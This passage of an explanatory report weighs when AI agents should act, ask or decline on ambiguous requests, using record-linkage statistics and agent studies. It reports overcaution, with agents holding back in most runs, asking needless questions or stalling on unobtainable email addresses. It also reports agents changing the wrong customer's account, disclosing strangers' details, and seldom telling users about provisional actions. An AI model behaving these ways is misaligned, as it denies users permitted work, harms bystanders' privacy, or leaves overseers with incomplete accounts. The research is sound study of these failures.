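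If the chance of a mistake were 16 percent, the expected cost at the lowest ratio would be 0.96 questions, and acting would be slightly better than asking. A better estimate would then be useful. Disclosure has the widest range in the table, so the operator should start by finding out whether the other Alexes are colleagues who could already see the contract or people outside the company.

Past incidents can help narrow the estimates, but a few mild ones can be misleading. Suppose one mistake in five is serious and costs 100 times as much as the others. The average mistake then costs about 21 times as much as a mild one. An operator who has seen only five mistakes has about a one in three chance of having seen no serious ones, and in that case would badly underestimate the average. For irreversible actions, it is safer to include the worst plausible case in the estimate than to rely on a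 short record.

The operator can also work out how much worse than a question a mistake must be to justify an existing agent's caution. In Babu and Indukuri's tests, the cautious agents held back in 68.3 percent of runs, while agents that acted directly chose the wrong record in 26 percent. If users could have answered every question correctly, caution would have been worthwhile whenever a mistake was more than 68.3 / 26 = 2.6 times as bad as a question. Emailing the wrong person or deleting the wrong file would easily exceed that threshold, but Babu and Indukuri had chosen tasks with easily confused targets. If agents held back just as often on everyday tasks where direct action went wrong only 1 percent of the time, a mistake would have to be more than 68 times as bad as a question to justify their caution.

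## Setting the thresholds for acting, asking and declining

Once an agent has a reliable confidence figure and a rough idea of how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble a question would cause, it can decide whether to act, ask or decline. Statisticians have two main ways of setting the thresholds between these choices. Fellegi and Sunter fixed the error rates they would accept, then minimized the number of reviews. Benjamin Tepping of the US Census Bureau assigned a loss to every mistake and every check, then minimized the total. Tepping's approach suits a single request better, but Fellegi and Sunter's shows more clearly why the evidence falls into three groups.

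### Fixing the error rates first

The Alex example has two yes-or-no clues, whether Alex is working on the launch and whether there has been recent contact, so there are four possible patterns. The table uses the same invented numbers as before and treats the clues as independent. The last two columns show the decision for each pattern under two sets of limits on false and missed matches.

| Pattern | The person meant (m) | Anyone else (u) | Ratio | Limits of 2% and 3% | Limits of 10% and 10% |
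|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch and contact | 0.63 | 0.02 | 31.5 | Link | Link |
| Launch only | 0.27 | 0.08 | 3.4 | Review | Link |
| Contact only | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.39 | Review | Non-link |
| Neither | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.04 | Non-link | Non-link |

To apply Fellegi and Sunter's rule, the statistician sorts the patterns by their ratios. The statistician then links patterns from the top down until the u-probabilities add up to the limit for false matches, and rejects patterns from the bottom up until the m-probabilities add up to the limit for missed matches. The remaining patterns go to review.

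If the limits are 2 percent false matches and 3 percent missed matches, linking the top pattern and rejecting the bottom one reaches both limits. The two middle patterns go to review, and they cover 34 percent of the people users mean and 26 percent of everyone else. If both limits are 10 percent, the agent can also link "launch only" and reject "contact only", so nothing goes to review.

Limits don't usually fit the patterns this neatly. If both were 5 percent, linking the top pattern would leave 3 points of the false-match allowance, but linking "launch only" would use 8. Fellegi and Sunter's full rule would then link a random three eighths of the "launch only" cases and send the rest to review. This makes sense for a statistician with millions of pairs, but a user would be surprised that an agent chose at random whether to ask. It is simpler to choose limits that fall between patterns.

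### Why sorting by the ratio works

Linking the pairs that show a given pattern raises the false match rate by the pattern's u-probability and links a share of the true matches equal to its m-probability. The best way to stay within the limit on false matches is therefore to start with the patterns that have the highest ratio of m to u, because they link the most true matches for a given increase in the false match rate.

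Linking a random quarter of the "launch only" cases instead would use the same 2 percent allowance but settle only 6.75 percent of the true matches, compared with 63 percent. The same argument applies at the bottom of the table, where the statistician wants to rule out as many wrong people as possible for each true match lost.

Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule within the same error limits sends fewer pairs to review. Their proof covers true matches and non-matches separately, so the result holds however common true matches are.

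### What the error rates leave out

That independence from the prior is convenient for linking files but a problem for a single request. The limit means the agent would accept at most 2 percent of the people the user did not mean. But the user cares how often an accepted person is the wrong one, which also depends on how many other people there are.

If an agent compares a request with an address book of 51 people, one of whom is the right person, an average of one of the other 50 will match both clues (50 × 0.02), while the right person will match them 63 percent of the time. Over many requests, about 61 percent of the links would be wrong. With the same 2 percent limit, about 6 percent would be wrong in an address book of three people.

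The user's history doesn't change whom the agent accepts either. When Alex Kumar's prior rose to 0.70 and Alex Chen's fell to 0.10, Chen's probability dropped from 0.84 to 0.56. Under the stricter limits, the agent would accept Chen in both cases. Under the looser limits, it would accept both Chen and Kumar, even though the user meant only one person.

Fellegi and Sunter knew that the prior would matter to anyone minimizing the overall chance of a mistake or the resulting loss. They also suggested choosing the two error limits by weighing the losses from each kind of decision, which brings their method close to Tepping's.

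### Pricing every action

In *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records* (1968), Tepping studied the subscriber lists of two large magazine publishers. When an order arrived, the publisher had to decide whether it came from someone already on the list. Tepping considered five actions, and one publisher's staff estimated the cost of each.

| Action | Cost if the records match | Cost if they don't |
|---|---|---|
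| Accept the match | $0.00 | $6.01 |
| Treat as a match for now, and check | $0.41 | $1.13 |
| Do nothing until more information arrives | $0.77 | $0.77 |
| Treat as different people for now, and check | $0.82 | $0.41 |
| Reject the match | $2.59 | $0.00 |

If *p* is the probability of a match, accepting the match outright has an expected loss of 6.01 × (1 − *p*). Treating the records as a match for now has an expected loss of 0.41 × *p* + 1.13 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when 4.88 × (1 − *p*) = 0.41 × *p*, which gives *p* = 4.88/5.29 = 0.92. Above that probability, accepting the match outright has the lower expected loss.

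The same calculation gives the other cutoffs. The two provisional actions have the same expected loss at 0.72/1.13 = 0.64. Rejecting the match has the lowest expected loss below 0.41/2.18 = 0.19.

Tepping applied these cutoffs to a sample of about 10,000 orders, which produced 192,125 pairs of records in 52 classes. The publishers' existing rule would have cost about $1,800 on this sample, compared with about $950 for the new one. Some of the saving came from one class of 544 pairs, of which only 87.5 percent were matches. The old rule accepted all of them, and the 68 false matches cost $408.68. Treating all 544 as matches for now and checking them would have cost $272.

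The saving is probably somewhat overstated, because Tepping chose the new actions using the same sample. The costs were also tentative, and the judgments of which pairs matched were not definitive. But Tepping argued that even rough guesses at the costs are extremely useful, and the estimated reduction was nearly half, so it could be off by a good deal and still be a saving.

Fellegi, in *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage*, calls Tepping's test "functionally equivalent" to the one Fellegi developed with Sunter. For a given prior, a higher ratio always means a higher probability, so a cutoff on one is also a cutoff on the other. The prior determines what ratio is needed to reach a given probability. For a probability of 0.99, a pair with a prior of one in two needs a ratio of 99, while a pair with a prior of one in 100 needs a ratio of 9,801.

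### Acting while the question waits

In Tepping's table, doing nothing until more information arrived always cost 77 cents, while the better of the two provisional actions never cost more than about 67 cents. The publisher therefore did better to treat the order one way or the other and correct it later if necessary.

This isn't always true for an agent. Suppose the agent is going to ask the user in any case, and only has to decide what to do until the answer comes. Let *W* be the cost of the delay and *U* the cost of undoing a mistake. If the agent waits, it pays *W*. If it acts provisionally and turns out to be wrong, it pays *U* and also *W*, because the task is late anyway. Acting provisionally is therefore cheaper when:

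(1 − *p*) × (*U* + *W*) < *W*, or equivalently *U* < *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

At a confidence of 0.65, the agent should act without asking only if having to undo a mistake would be less than about 1.9 times as bad as the delay. At 0.84, the limit rises to 5.25 times. Reserving a meeting room in Alex Chen's building overnight would probably pass this test, since the agent can release the room in the morning. Sending Chen the contract would not, because the agent can't undo the disclosure if Chen is the wrong Alex. If the user is likely to answer within seconds, the delay does almost no harm and the agent should usually wait.

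An agent can also spend less time waiting for an answer by working on parts of the task that don't depend on it. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modeled agents that can do this. They found that an agent with more of this work left may do better to ask sooner, because the user can answer while the agent works. For the Alex request, the agent could ask about the recipient first and then find the latest version of the contract and draft the email.

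### The agent's own rule

Tepping's method becomes very simple when the agent can only act or ask. Let *E* be the cost of a mistake and *Q* the cost of a question, and assume for now that the user's answer is always right. Acting on the best candidate costs (1 − *p*) × *E* on average, while asking costs *Q*. The agent should act if:

(1 − *p*) × *E* < *Q*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *Q*/*E*

The *act threshold*, 1 − *Q*/*E*, is the confidence above which the agent acts without asking. The table shows the result for an agent that is 0.84 confident that the user meant Alex Chen, with *Q* set to 1.

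| Cost of a mistake | Expected cost of acting | Act threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.67 | Act |
| 20 | 3.2 | 0.95 | Ask |
| 100 | 16 | 0.99 | Ask |

A confidence level high enough for sending a lunch invitation may be too low for sending a contract, so a single threshold for every task works badly. *Value of Information* (2026) describes hand-tuned confidence thresholds as brittle because they don't carry over from one set of stakes to another. Anyone who sets a threshold is also deciding, perhaps without realizing it, how much worse a mistake is than a question. The operator in the earlier example who let the agent send contracts at 0.80 was in effect treating a misdirected contract as only five times as bad as a question. Setting a gate that requires both a minimum score and a minimum lead over the runner-up involves the same kind of judgment.

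Overconfidence can lead an agent to act when it should ask, even when little is at stake. If the agent estimates a 0.84 probability that its match is correct but the true probability is 0.65, acting on the lunch invitation has an expected loss of 0.35 × 3 = 1.05, which is higher than the expected loss from asking.

### The same rule in other fields

Engineers call this rule the *reject option*. C. K. Chow worked it out for machines that read printed characters. The machine should refuse to name a character when its chance of error exceeds the penalty for a refusal divided by the penalty for an error. According to Wang and colleagues, Eric Horvitz argued in 1999 that software should use decision theory to choose when to act and when to involve the user.

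Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, applied the idea to a shopping assistant that must work out which item a customer means. The assistant gains 1 point for the right item, loses 1 for the wrong item and loses 0.1 for each question. Choosing the wrong item instead of the right one therefore lowers its score by 2 points, as much as asking 20 questions. The threshold for acting is 0.95 if one question would identify the item. If it took three questions, the threshold would fall to 0.85 because the penalty for asking would triple.

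Record linkage has its own version. Sadinle (2016), in *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage*, assigns a loss *R* to leaving a record undecided. Linking it to something when its true partner isn't in the file has a loss *F*, and linking it to the wrong record when its true partner is there has a loss *G*. If leaving a record undecided costs at most half as much as any mistake, and *G* is at least as large as *F*, the rule is to link the record to a candidate only if:

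P(candidate) > 1 − *R*/*F* + [(*G* − *F*)/*F*] × P(some other candidate)

When *F* and *G* are equal, the last term disappears and the formula becomes the agent's rule again, with *R* as the loss from asking. Sadinle sets *G* higher than *F* because a link to the wrong record also means that the true partner won't be matched correctly. In the paper's simulations, *R* is 0.1, *F* is 1 and *G* is 2. If an agent used these values and gave Chen a probability of 0.93, the other Alexes 0.05 and "none of these" 0.02, it would need a probability above 0.95 to choose Chen, so it would leave the choice undecided.

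Sadinle also shows that without this option, the best decision can be to declare no match even when there are several plausible ones. Suppose one file has a John Doe born in 1990, and the other has a John M. Doe, a John H. Doe and a John G. Doe all born that year. If each is equally likely to be the right one, none reaches a probability of one half, so under the usual losses the computer should declare that John Doe has no match. An agent that followed the same rule and found three equally plausible Alexes would report that there was no such person.

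Some researchers accept this drawback. Stringham (2021), in *Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters*, links Civil War veterans to the 1900 US census and leaves out the undecided option, calling unclassified pairs "often an undesirable property". A historian who needs a finished dataset can't ask the veterans which records are theirs. An agent can usually ask its user, so it has less reason to force a decision.

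### When the user might be wrong

Users sometimes misread a question or pick the wrong name from a list. If the answer is wrong with probability ε and the agent always follows it, asking costs *Q* + ε × *E*. The agent should then ask only if:

1 − *p* > *Q*/*E* + ε

*CAPTURE* (2026), a study of AI agents that remember their users' preferences, proves a rule of this form for choices between two options. If the penalty is 1 for asking and 100 for a mistake, the agent should act above a confidence of 0.99 when users' answers are always right, but above 0.94 when 5 percent of answers are wrong. An agent that is 0.95 confident should therefore act in the second case, because the user's answer would be no more reliable than its own choice and asking would add a penalty. The proof assumes that users are equally likely to answer wrongly whichever option is correct, and it provides no evidence of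 how often users answer wrongly in practice.

An agent can do better by combining the user's answer with what it already knows. Suppose it is 95 percent confident that the user meant Chen, the only other candidate is Kumar, and the user replies "Kumar". If answers are wrong 5 percent of the time, the reply offsets the agent's earlier confidence, and Chen and Kumar are equally likely. The agent should check again before sending anything.

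### Looking again, or declining

Another lookup may be less trouble than a question, but it is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. Tepping similarly noted that dividing a class of records into smaller ones saves money only when the smaller classes require different actions. If the act threshold is 0.99 and the best possible search result would raise Chen's probability from 0.84 to 0.95, the agent will have to ask anyway and may as well skip the search.

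Each failed search also makes the next one less promising. Let *r* be the chance that the records contain the answer, and *s* the chance that one search finds it if it is there. Wang and colleagues calculate that after *k* failures, the next search succeeds with probability:

*r* × *s* × (1 − *s*)^*k* / [1 − *r* + *r* × (1 − *s*)^*k*]

If *r* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.6, the first search has a 30 percent chance of success, the second has a 17 percent chance if the first fails, and the third has an 8 percent chance if the first two fail. Suppose a search is a tenth as much of a burden as a question and causes no delay. A search is then worthwhile if it has more than a 10 percent chance of making the question unnecessary, so the agent should search up to twice and ask if both searches fail.

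Declining makes sense when acting is too risky and a question is unlikely to help. Let *D* be the loss from leaving the task undone and *h* the chance that the user can tell the candidates apart. If the agent declines at once, the loss is *D*. If it asks first and declines only when the answer doesn't help, the expected loss is *Q* + (1 − *h*) × *D*, so asking is better when *h* × *D* > *Q*.

If leaving the task undone is ten times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask whenever the user has more than a 10 percent chance of being able to help. In the retail test by Zhao and colleagues, a third of the customers could give more than a name and a zip code. If the extra information was enough to identify their accounts, a question would be worth asking even though it would fail two times out of three. An agent that already knows the user has nothing to add should decline immediately.

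### Several names in one request

Suppose the user says, "Send the contract to Alex, copy Sam and attach the latest budget." The agent is 95% confident about each of the three, and a mistake about any of them is ten times as bad as asking a question. If it considers each one separately, the expected loss from acting is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, compared with 1 for asking, so it would act without asking about any of them.

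However, if the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is only 0.95³, or 86 percent. A single message asking the user to confirm both people and the file may take little more effort to answer than a question about one of them. If that message costs 1, the agent should send it, because the three expected costs add up to 1.5. An agent should compare the cost of a question with the combined expected cost of all the doubts it could settle.

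A similar problem arises when several agents work for one person, since each question delays the answers to the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule applied to each task separately is always optimal. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its total cost was on average within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible, and 18 to 31 percent lower than under three common rules for deciding when to ask. The simulations assumed that answers were always correct and that the chances of finding information were known, so the savings in practice could be smaller.

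### A standard that ignores the odds

Zhao and colleagues reject the idea that an agent may act whenever the odds are good enough. They start from what a request takes for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that exactly one reservation fits. Under their look-or-ask standard, an agent may act only if every such assumption meets at least one of three conditions:

- *Settled*: what the agent has seen shows that the assumption is true. Formally, it holds in every state of the database that could have produced the agent's search results.
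- *Resolved*: the agent has asked about the assumption, and the user has confirmed it or authorized the action anyway.
- *Disclosed*: the agent has told the user about the doubt while it is still possible to undo the action.

If a search lists every matching reservation and there is only one, the agent may cancel it. If there are two, the agent has to ask which one the user meant, or cancel one and tell the user while the airline can still restore it. This applies whether the probability that the user meant the first reservation is 0.5 or 0.99.

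The standard resembles a principle from the law on people who act for others. Zhao and colleagues quote the American Law Institute's 1958 summary of that law, under which a person who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act.

The look-or-ask standard doesn't require the agent to know *p* or *E*, which are both hard to estimate, as the census program's error rates and the wide range for a misdirected contract showed. An agent that relies on bad estimates can do the arithmetic correctly and still make a bad decision. The standard also lets an auditor read the log and check what the agent saw, asked and disclosed.

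There is also a moral argument, about who bears the risk. Suppose a mistake is 100 times as bad as a question and the agent is 99.5 percent confident. Under the expected-cost rule, the agent should act, since 0.005 × 100 is less than 1. Over a million requests, this saves users a million questions and causes 5,000 mistakes. If each mistake cancels a stranger's flight, the people who lose their flights are not the users who were spared the questions. A user can accept a risk to their own affairs, but has no obvious right to accept one for a stranger who is also named Sophia Silva.

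### The case for weighing costs

The main objection to the look-or-ask standard is that certainty can require too many questions. When a search tool returns only the first match, the agent has to ask every time, even if there is only one record. Suppose one name in 1,000 belongs to two people, and the first match is the wrong person half the time. The agent would ask 2,000 questions to prevent one mistake. If a mistake is 100 times as bad as a question, that is 20 times too many.

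In ordinary requests, users also rely on habits that suggest whom or what they mean but don't prove it. If a user has sent every contract for three years to Alex Chen, a human assistant would send the next one to Chen. Nothing in the database rules out another Alex, so an agent that followed the standard strictly would have to ask.

An agent has no reason to ask which entry the user meant when every choice would have the same result. If the address book lists Alex Chen twice with the same email address, the agent can't tell which entry the user meant, but the email will reach the same person.

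The best experimental evidence for weighing costs comes from Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their method, REVOIR, uses a language model to estimate whether a question is worthwhile:

1. The model lists several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It writes some possible questions and simulates how a user with each intention would answer.
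3. It estimates how well it could do the task after each answer, and subtracts the effort of reading and answering the question.
4. It asks the best question only if the result is better than acting immediately.

The researchers tested this on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelet for somebody with unstated preferences. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked scored about 6 points lower than REVOIR. On a separate set of ambiguous questions, a version of the method that asked until it was sufficiently certain gave answers of similar quality but asked more clarifying questions.

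The most relevant result is that REVOIR asked fewer questions, and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer afterwards. In a comparison using one small model, every other method needed more of both combined. But a language model played the users in all these tests, and a mistake meant only a poor answer or a breakfast the user didn't like. The results support acting first when corrections take little effort, but they provide little evidence about actions such as cancelling the wrong person's flight.

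### Telling the user in time

Both approaches allow an agent to act on a doubtful choice if the user can reverse the action. The look-or-ask standard also requires the agent to tell the user. Under the expected-cost rule, telling the user reduces the harm from a mistake, by an amount that depends on whether the user reads the message in time.

Suppose the loss is 100 for an uncorrected mistake, 2 for a mistake undone in time, and 1 for asking a question, and the agent is 84 percent confident. If users read the notice in time 90 percent of the time, the average loss from a mistake is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8. The expected loss from acting is 0.16 × 11.8 ≈ 1.9, so asking is better. If users read the notice in time 99 percent of the time, the expected loss from acting falls to about 0.5, and acting is better as long as reading the notice adds a loss of less than about 0.5. An "undo" button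 that disappears after 30 seconds is therefore of little use when the user is away.

Agents can't be relied on to give this notice. Zhao and colleagues made the action reversible for 13 of the earlier agents and gave them a tool to restore the record. Agents that had held back when the search counted a second match then acted more often. But of the 12 agents that acted, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs where they acted. A developer who wants to allow provisional actions should have the surrounding software send the notice automatically and keep the action reversible until the user has had a reasonable chance to see the notice.

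### Choosing between the two

The two approaches differ mainly over irreversible actions when the agent is confident but not certain. When an action is easy to undo, both let the agent go ahead and tell the user. As a mistake becomes more serious, the act threshold 1 − *Q*/*E* approaches 1, so the expected-cost rule also requires near certainty.

For those actions, the look-or-ask standard seems the better default when a mistake would harm somebody other than the user, because that person has not agreed to the risk and the agent's estimates are least reliable for rare, serious mistakes. If the agent asks too many questions because a tool shows only the first match, the developer should fix the tool. When only the user's time or convenience is at stake, it makes more sense to weigh the risk of a mistake against the inconvenience of a question, and the user can choose how cautious the agent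 should be.

Under both approaches, the agent should ask before acting on "send the contract to Alex from the launch". Chen and Kumar both worked on the launch, the agent can't take back what the recipient reads, and 0.84 is far below a threshold of 0.99. If the user had wanted to invite Alex to lunch, the agent could send Chen a calendar invitation and immediately tell the user that it had chosen Alex Chen over Alex Kumar. If that was the wrong Alex, the user could still withdraw the invitation, and fixing the mistake would take little more than an awkward message to Chen.

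## Asking the question and judging the answer

A question helps only if the user's reply would depend on whom they meant. If the agent asks "Shall I send the contract to Alex now?", the user will probably say yes, whichever Alex they have in mind, and the agent still won't know which Alex they meant.

### Choosing what to ask

Suppose the agent has corrected its overconfidence and now gives Alex Chen a probability of 0.65, Alex Kumar 0.20, Alex Ortiz 0.05 and "none of these" 0.10. Chen and Kumar work for the user's own company, Ortiz works for a supplier, and any other Alex works somewhere else. Making a mistake is 100 times as bad as asking a question.

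Each question divides the candidates into groups, and the user would give the same reply for everyone in a group. After the reply, the agent can pick the likeliest candidate in the group that remains. Its overall chance of being right is therefore the sum of the highest probabilities in all the groups, and the question is worth:

drop in expected loss = *E* × (sum of the highest probability in each group − highest probability now)

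Here *E* is the cost of a mistake. The table applies the formula to four questions, assuming that the user answers correctly.

| Question | Groups | Chance of being right | Drop in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall I send it to Alex now?" | Everyone together | 0.65 | 0 |
| "Which company does Alex work for?" | Chen and Kumar; Ortiz; none of these | 0.80 | 15 |
| "Did you mean Alex Chen?" | Chen; everyone else | 0.85 | 20 |
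| "What is Alex's surname?" | Each one separate | 1.00 | 35 |

Asking about the company can't separate Chen from Kumar, and most of the doubt is between those two. Asking for the surname separates everyone.

The formula covers only the next question, so it undervalues questions that the agent can follow up. If the user didn't mean Chen, the agent can ask about Kumar and then, if necessary, about Ortiz. Asking this way takes 1 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 1.5 questions on average and prevents as many mistakes as asking for the surname.

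The user also has to know the answer. Someone who says "Alex from the launch" may have forgotten Alex's surname. If the user has only a 40 percent chance of remembering it, asking for it lowers the expected loss by 0.4 × 35 = 14. Asking for the company would then be slightly better, if the user is sure to know it. A list of the three full names with "someone else" at the end may be better still, because people can often recognize a name they can't recall.

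### How SAGE-Agent chooses its questions

Suri and colleagues built an agent, SAGE-Agent, that uses the same formula without the cost *E*. It applies the formula to the details that a tool needs, such as a recipient, a file or a date:

1. A language model proposes several tool calls that might carry out the request and marks any detail it doesn't know.
2. The agent gives each call a probability, which is lower when the unknown details have more possible values.
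3. If one call is likely enough, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, the model writes some questions and notes which details each one would settle.
4. The agent calculates how much each question would raise its chance of making the right call, then subtracts 0.5 for every earlier question about the same detail.
5. It asks the question with the highest score, rules out the values that the reply excludes, and repeats the process.
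6. If the highest score is less than a tenth of the best call's probability, or the agent has reached its limit on questions, it carries out the best call without asking again.

The researchers compared SAGE-Agent with four other ways of asking questions, on tasks involving documents, vehicles, stock trading, travel and files. A language model played the user. The table shows SAGE-Agent's results with GPT-4o, an older model, next to those of the most accurate alternative for each kind of request.

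| Request | Right calls: SAGE-Agent | Right calls: best alternative | Questions: SAGE-Agent | Questions: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details missing or unclear | 59.7% | 55.7% | 1.39 | 2.56 |
| Complete | 71.7% | 68.1% | 1.08 | 2.10 |
| Impossible as stated | 67.3% | 65.3% | 1.26 | 2.63 |

SAGE-Agent's main advantage is that it asked about half as many questions. Its gains in accuracy are small, and chance could explain part of them because scores varied so much between tasks. It also asked unnecessary questions, averaging about one per task even when the request contained everything it needed.

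The penalty for repetition accounts for some of the reduction in questions. In a smaller comparison, adding it cut their number by 18 to 27 percent and hardly changed accuracy.

But in a collision, the same penalty can block a question that the agent needs to ask. Suppose the agent asks which Sophia Silva the user meant and the reply fits both reservations. Another question could raise the agent's chance of being right from 0.5 to 1, but the penalty of 0.5 offsets the whole gain. SAGE-Agent's rule would then have it cancel one of the two flights. Its formula gives every mistake the same weight, so it would do this no matter how much harm the wrong cancellation caused. A developer could fix both problems by multiplying the gain by the harm a mistake would cause, and by applying the penalty only when the earlier reply settled the detail.

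### Two customers with the same name and zip code

A question can also reveal information about people the user did not mean. This hardly matters when the candidates come from the user's own address book, but it matters when they are other customers of a shop.

The retail test by Zhao and colleagues also measured this risk. When the lookup returned only the second customer with the same name and zip code, the 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. In more than 90 percent, they told the user something from the stranger's records, such as an email address or an order number. Neither error happened when the lookup returned the right customer, so the outcome depended on the order in which the shop had stored the two accounts.

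The researchers compared this lookup with three others. One returned both accounts, and another returned both with part of the street address hidden, for example "7** Park Avenue". The last, which they call a *street check*, returned neither account until the agent supplied a street matching one of them. The table covers tests in which the simulated customer knew their street and would give it if asked. Where the order of the accounts could matter, the figures are averages over both orders.

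| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Disclosed the stranger's details | Named the stranger's street | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second customer | – | – | – | 66% |
| First match only | 13% | 46% | 14% | 38% |
| Both accounts | 4% | 30% | 11% | 55% |
| Both, street partly hidden | 1% | 8% | 64% | 64% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

When the lookup returned both accounts, the agents could see that they had to choose. Changes to the wrong account fell to about 4 percent, or 5 percent when the customers had only the information in the original tasks. But the agents usually opened both profiles to tell the accounts apart, and then often repeated information from the wrong one.

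Hiding part of the address prevented most of these disclosures, but many agents then revealed the street of a stranger with the same name by asking the customer to choose between the two partly hidden addresses.

The lookup did not force them to do this. When it returned the second customer first, Claude Opus 5.5 named the stranger's street in only 1 of 37 conversations, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 31. An agent can ask "What is your street address?" and compare the reply with the addresses it sees. This also makes it harder for an impostor to pass, because someone who knows neither street has a 50 percent chance of guessing right when given a list of two.

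### What a street check can't do

With the street check, agents made no wrong-account changes and no disclosures, but the check's design guarantees this when the customer gives their true street. Agents also completed about as many tasks as when there was only one customer, which is more informative. None of the 13 agents fell more than 6 percentage points below its own earlier rate.

The check specifies which detail the agent should ask for and hides both accounts until the detail matches. Zhao and colleagues did not test these two changes separately, so it's unclear how much each contributes to the high completion rate.

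The simulated customers always told the truth and knew the street on file, but a real customer who has moved may give a correct address that matches neither account. The agent also has to ask for a detail that differs between the candidates. Winkler's two farmers named John Smith, who might be father and son, both gave their address as Rural Route 1. A street check would return neither record, and the agent would have to ask for something else.

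A street check also doesn't prove who the customer is. Anyone who knows a customer's name, zip code and street would pass, and neighbors, former partners and delivery drivers often know all three. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend adding *authentication*, a separate check that users are who they claim to be, such as a password or a code sent to their phone. If the customer has already logged in, the agent can take the account from the login instead of identifying it by name.

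### Asking for a detail the user doesn't have

The newest models that Zhao and colleagues ran in the retail test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were good at noticing the second customer. They changed the wrong account in 18 of 80 conversations when the lookup returned only the first match, but never when it returned both accounts.

But the models also completed only 11 of the 80 tasks in those conversations. Two thirds of the customers knew only their name and zip code, and the models usually responded to the collision by asking for an email address, which no customer could give. Across this version of the test and one with a stricter identification rule, the models asked for an email address in 141 of 147 failed conversations.

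What the customers knew made a large difference. When the simulated customers knew their street, the two models completed 36 of the 80 tasks with both accounts listed and 64 with the street check. An email address distinguishes accounts very well, but asking for one doesn't help if the customer can't supply it. A developer can instead list several details that would identify an account and let the customer choose one they know.

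A badly chosen rule can prevent the agent from completing most tasks, even for customers whose names are unique. In another version of the test, the lookup always returned a warning that other users might match, and the agent had an added instruction not to accept a name and zip code as identification in that case. The instruction gave the email address as an example of sufficient information. On tasks with only one matching customer, the two models' completions fell from 67 of 80 to 2 of 80.

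### Checking whether the reply settles anything

An agent can ask a good question and then misread the answer. In some of the conversations just described, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol told the customer that they had doubts about the account and then changed the wrong one. Zhao and colleagues found 14 such cases and checked what the customer had said in between. No customer gave a detail that identified the account. Ten replied with something that could not distinguish the two accounts, and four told the agent to continue with an account that the agent had already described as verified.

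The earlier agents made similar mistakes when they could see both accounts. In 67 conversations, they asked which account was meant and still changed the wrong one. In 36 of these, the customer had only confirmed the agent's choice, and in 28 the customer had given a detail from the wrong account. These customers, played by a language model, had no email address of their own and often picked one that the agent had listed. People might be less willing to claim a stranger's email address, but a list of options can still prompt someone to choose an answer without knowing whether it is right.

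The agent should compare the reply with every candidate, including those it thinks unlikely. If exactly one candidate fits, the agent can conclude that the user meant that one. If two fit, the agent needs a different detail. If none fits, the record may be out of date, or the search may have missed the right person.

The agent can also score the reply with a likelihood ratio, as it would any other clue. If a customer repeats a zip code that both accounts share, the ratio is 1 and the probabilities don't change.

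### How well people review records

An operator can also send doubtful cases to its own staff, for example when the user is away. These reviewers, like the clerks in record linkage, can judge only from the records.

Clerks matching records without a computer made many mistakes. *Record Linkage*, a set of US Census Bureau slides by Yancey, compares matching done entirely by clerks with two later rounds in which a computer settled most cases.

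| | Clerks only | 1988 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share matched by computer | 0% | 70% | 75% |
| Clerks | 3,000 | 600 | 200 |
| Months of work | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| False matches | 5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The files and procedures changed between rounds, so the comparison isn't a controlled test. But it gives no reason to treat clerks' decisions as the truth, and other Census Bureau evidence supports the same conclusion. In Winkler's example of the farm mailing list, the 1992 software alone found almost as many duplicates (12.8 percent of records) as the 1987 software and clerks found together (14.1 percent).

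Clerks had particular trouble finding matches. Before computers, they worked from alphabetical printouts, and Winkler notes that they could miss a match between two records of the same business if an unusual spelling put them several pages apart.

Doidge, Christen and Harron write in *Quality assessment in data linkage* that people can outperform a linkage program only if they have enough information to decide, which may mean giving them something the program lacks, such as the original handwritten forms. If the details that distinguish two people are missing, neither a person nor a program can decide correctly. Winkler writes that records with missing or contradictory names and addresses need additional information, though people are often better than software at interpreting it.

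Reviewers also see only the cases that the program sends them. Doidge and colleagues explain that clerks usually check pairs the program accepted or nearly accepted, so they are better at finding false matches than missed ones. The same problem arises when an operator's staff see only the agent's shortlist. If the shortlist contains only Chen and Kumar, a reviewer may choose carefully between them and never learn that the user meant Aleksandr Volkov.

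Language models can take over some of this work. The best model Smith and colleagues tested on sanctions lists agreed with human analysts on nearly every pair. Zhao and colleagues also had Gemini 3.8 Flash look for disclosures in 40 finished conversations from the retail test, and it agreed with their automatic rule in 38. In the other two, the model counted text the customer never saw.

A second model given the same request and search results may also find an email that the first one missed. But if the records fit two people equally well, it can only guess which one the user meant.

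### Confirming a patient or typing in who it is

Users who know the right answer can still give the wrong one through inattention. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where clinicians sometimes order drugs and tests on a computer with the wrong patient's record open.

To count wrong-patient orders, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, used a *retract-and-reorder* measure. It searches the hospital's logs for cases where a clinician places an order for one patient, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next 10. The researchers checked 223 such events, and 170 (76 percent) were wrong-patient orders. They checked by telephoning the clinicians soon afterwards, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*.

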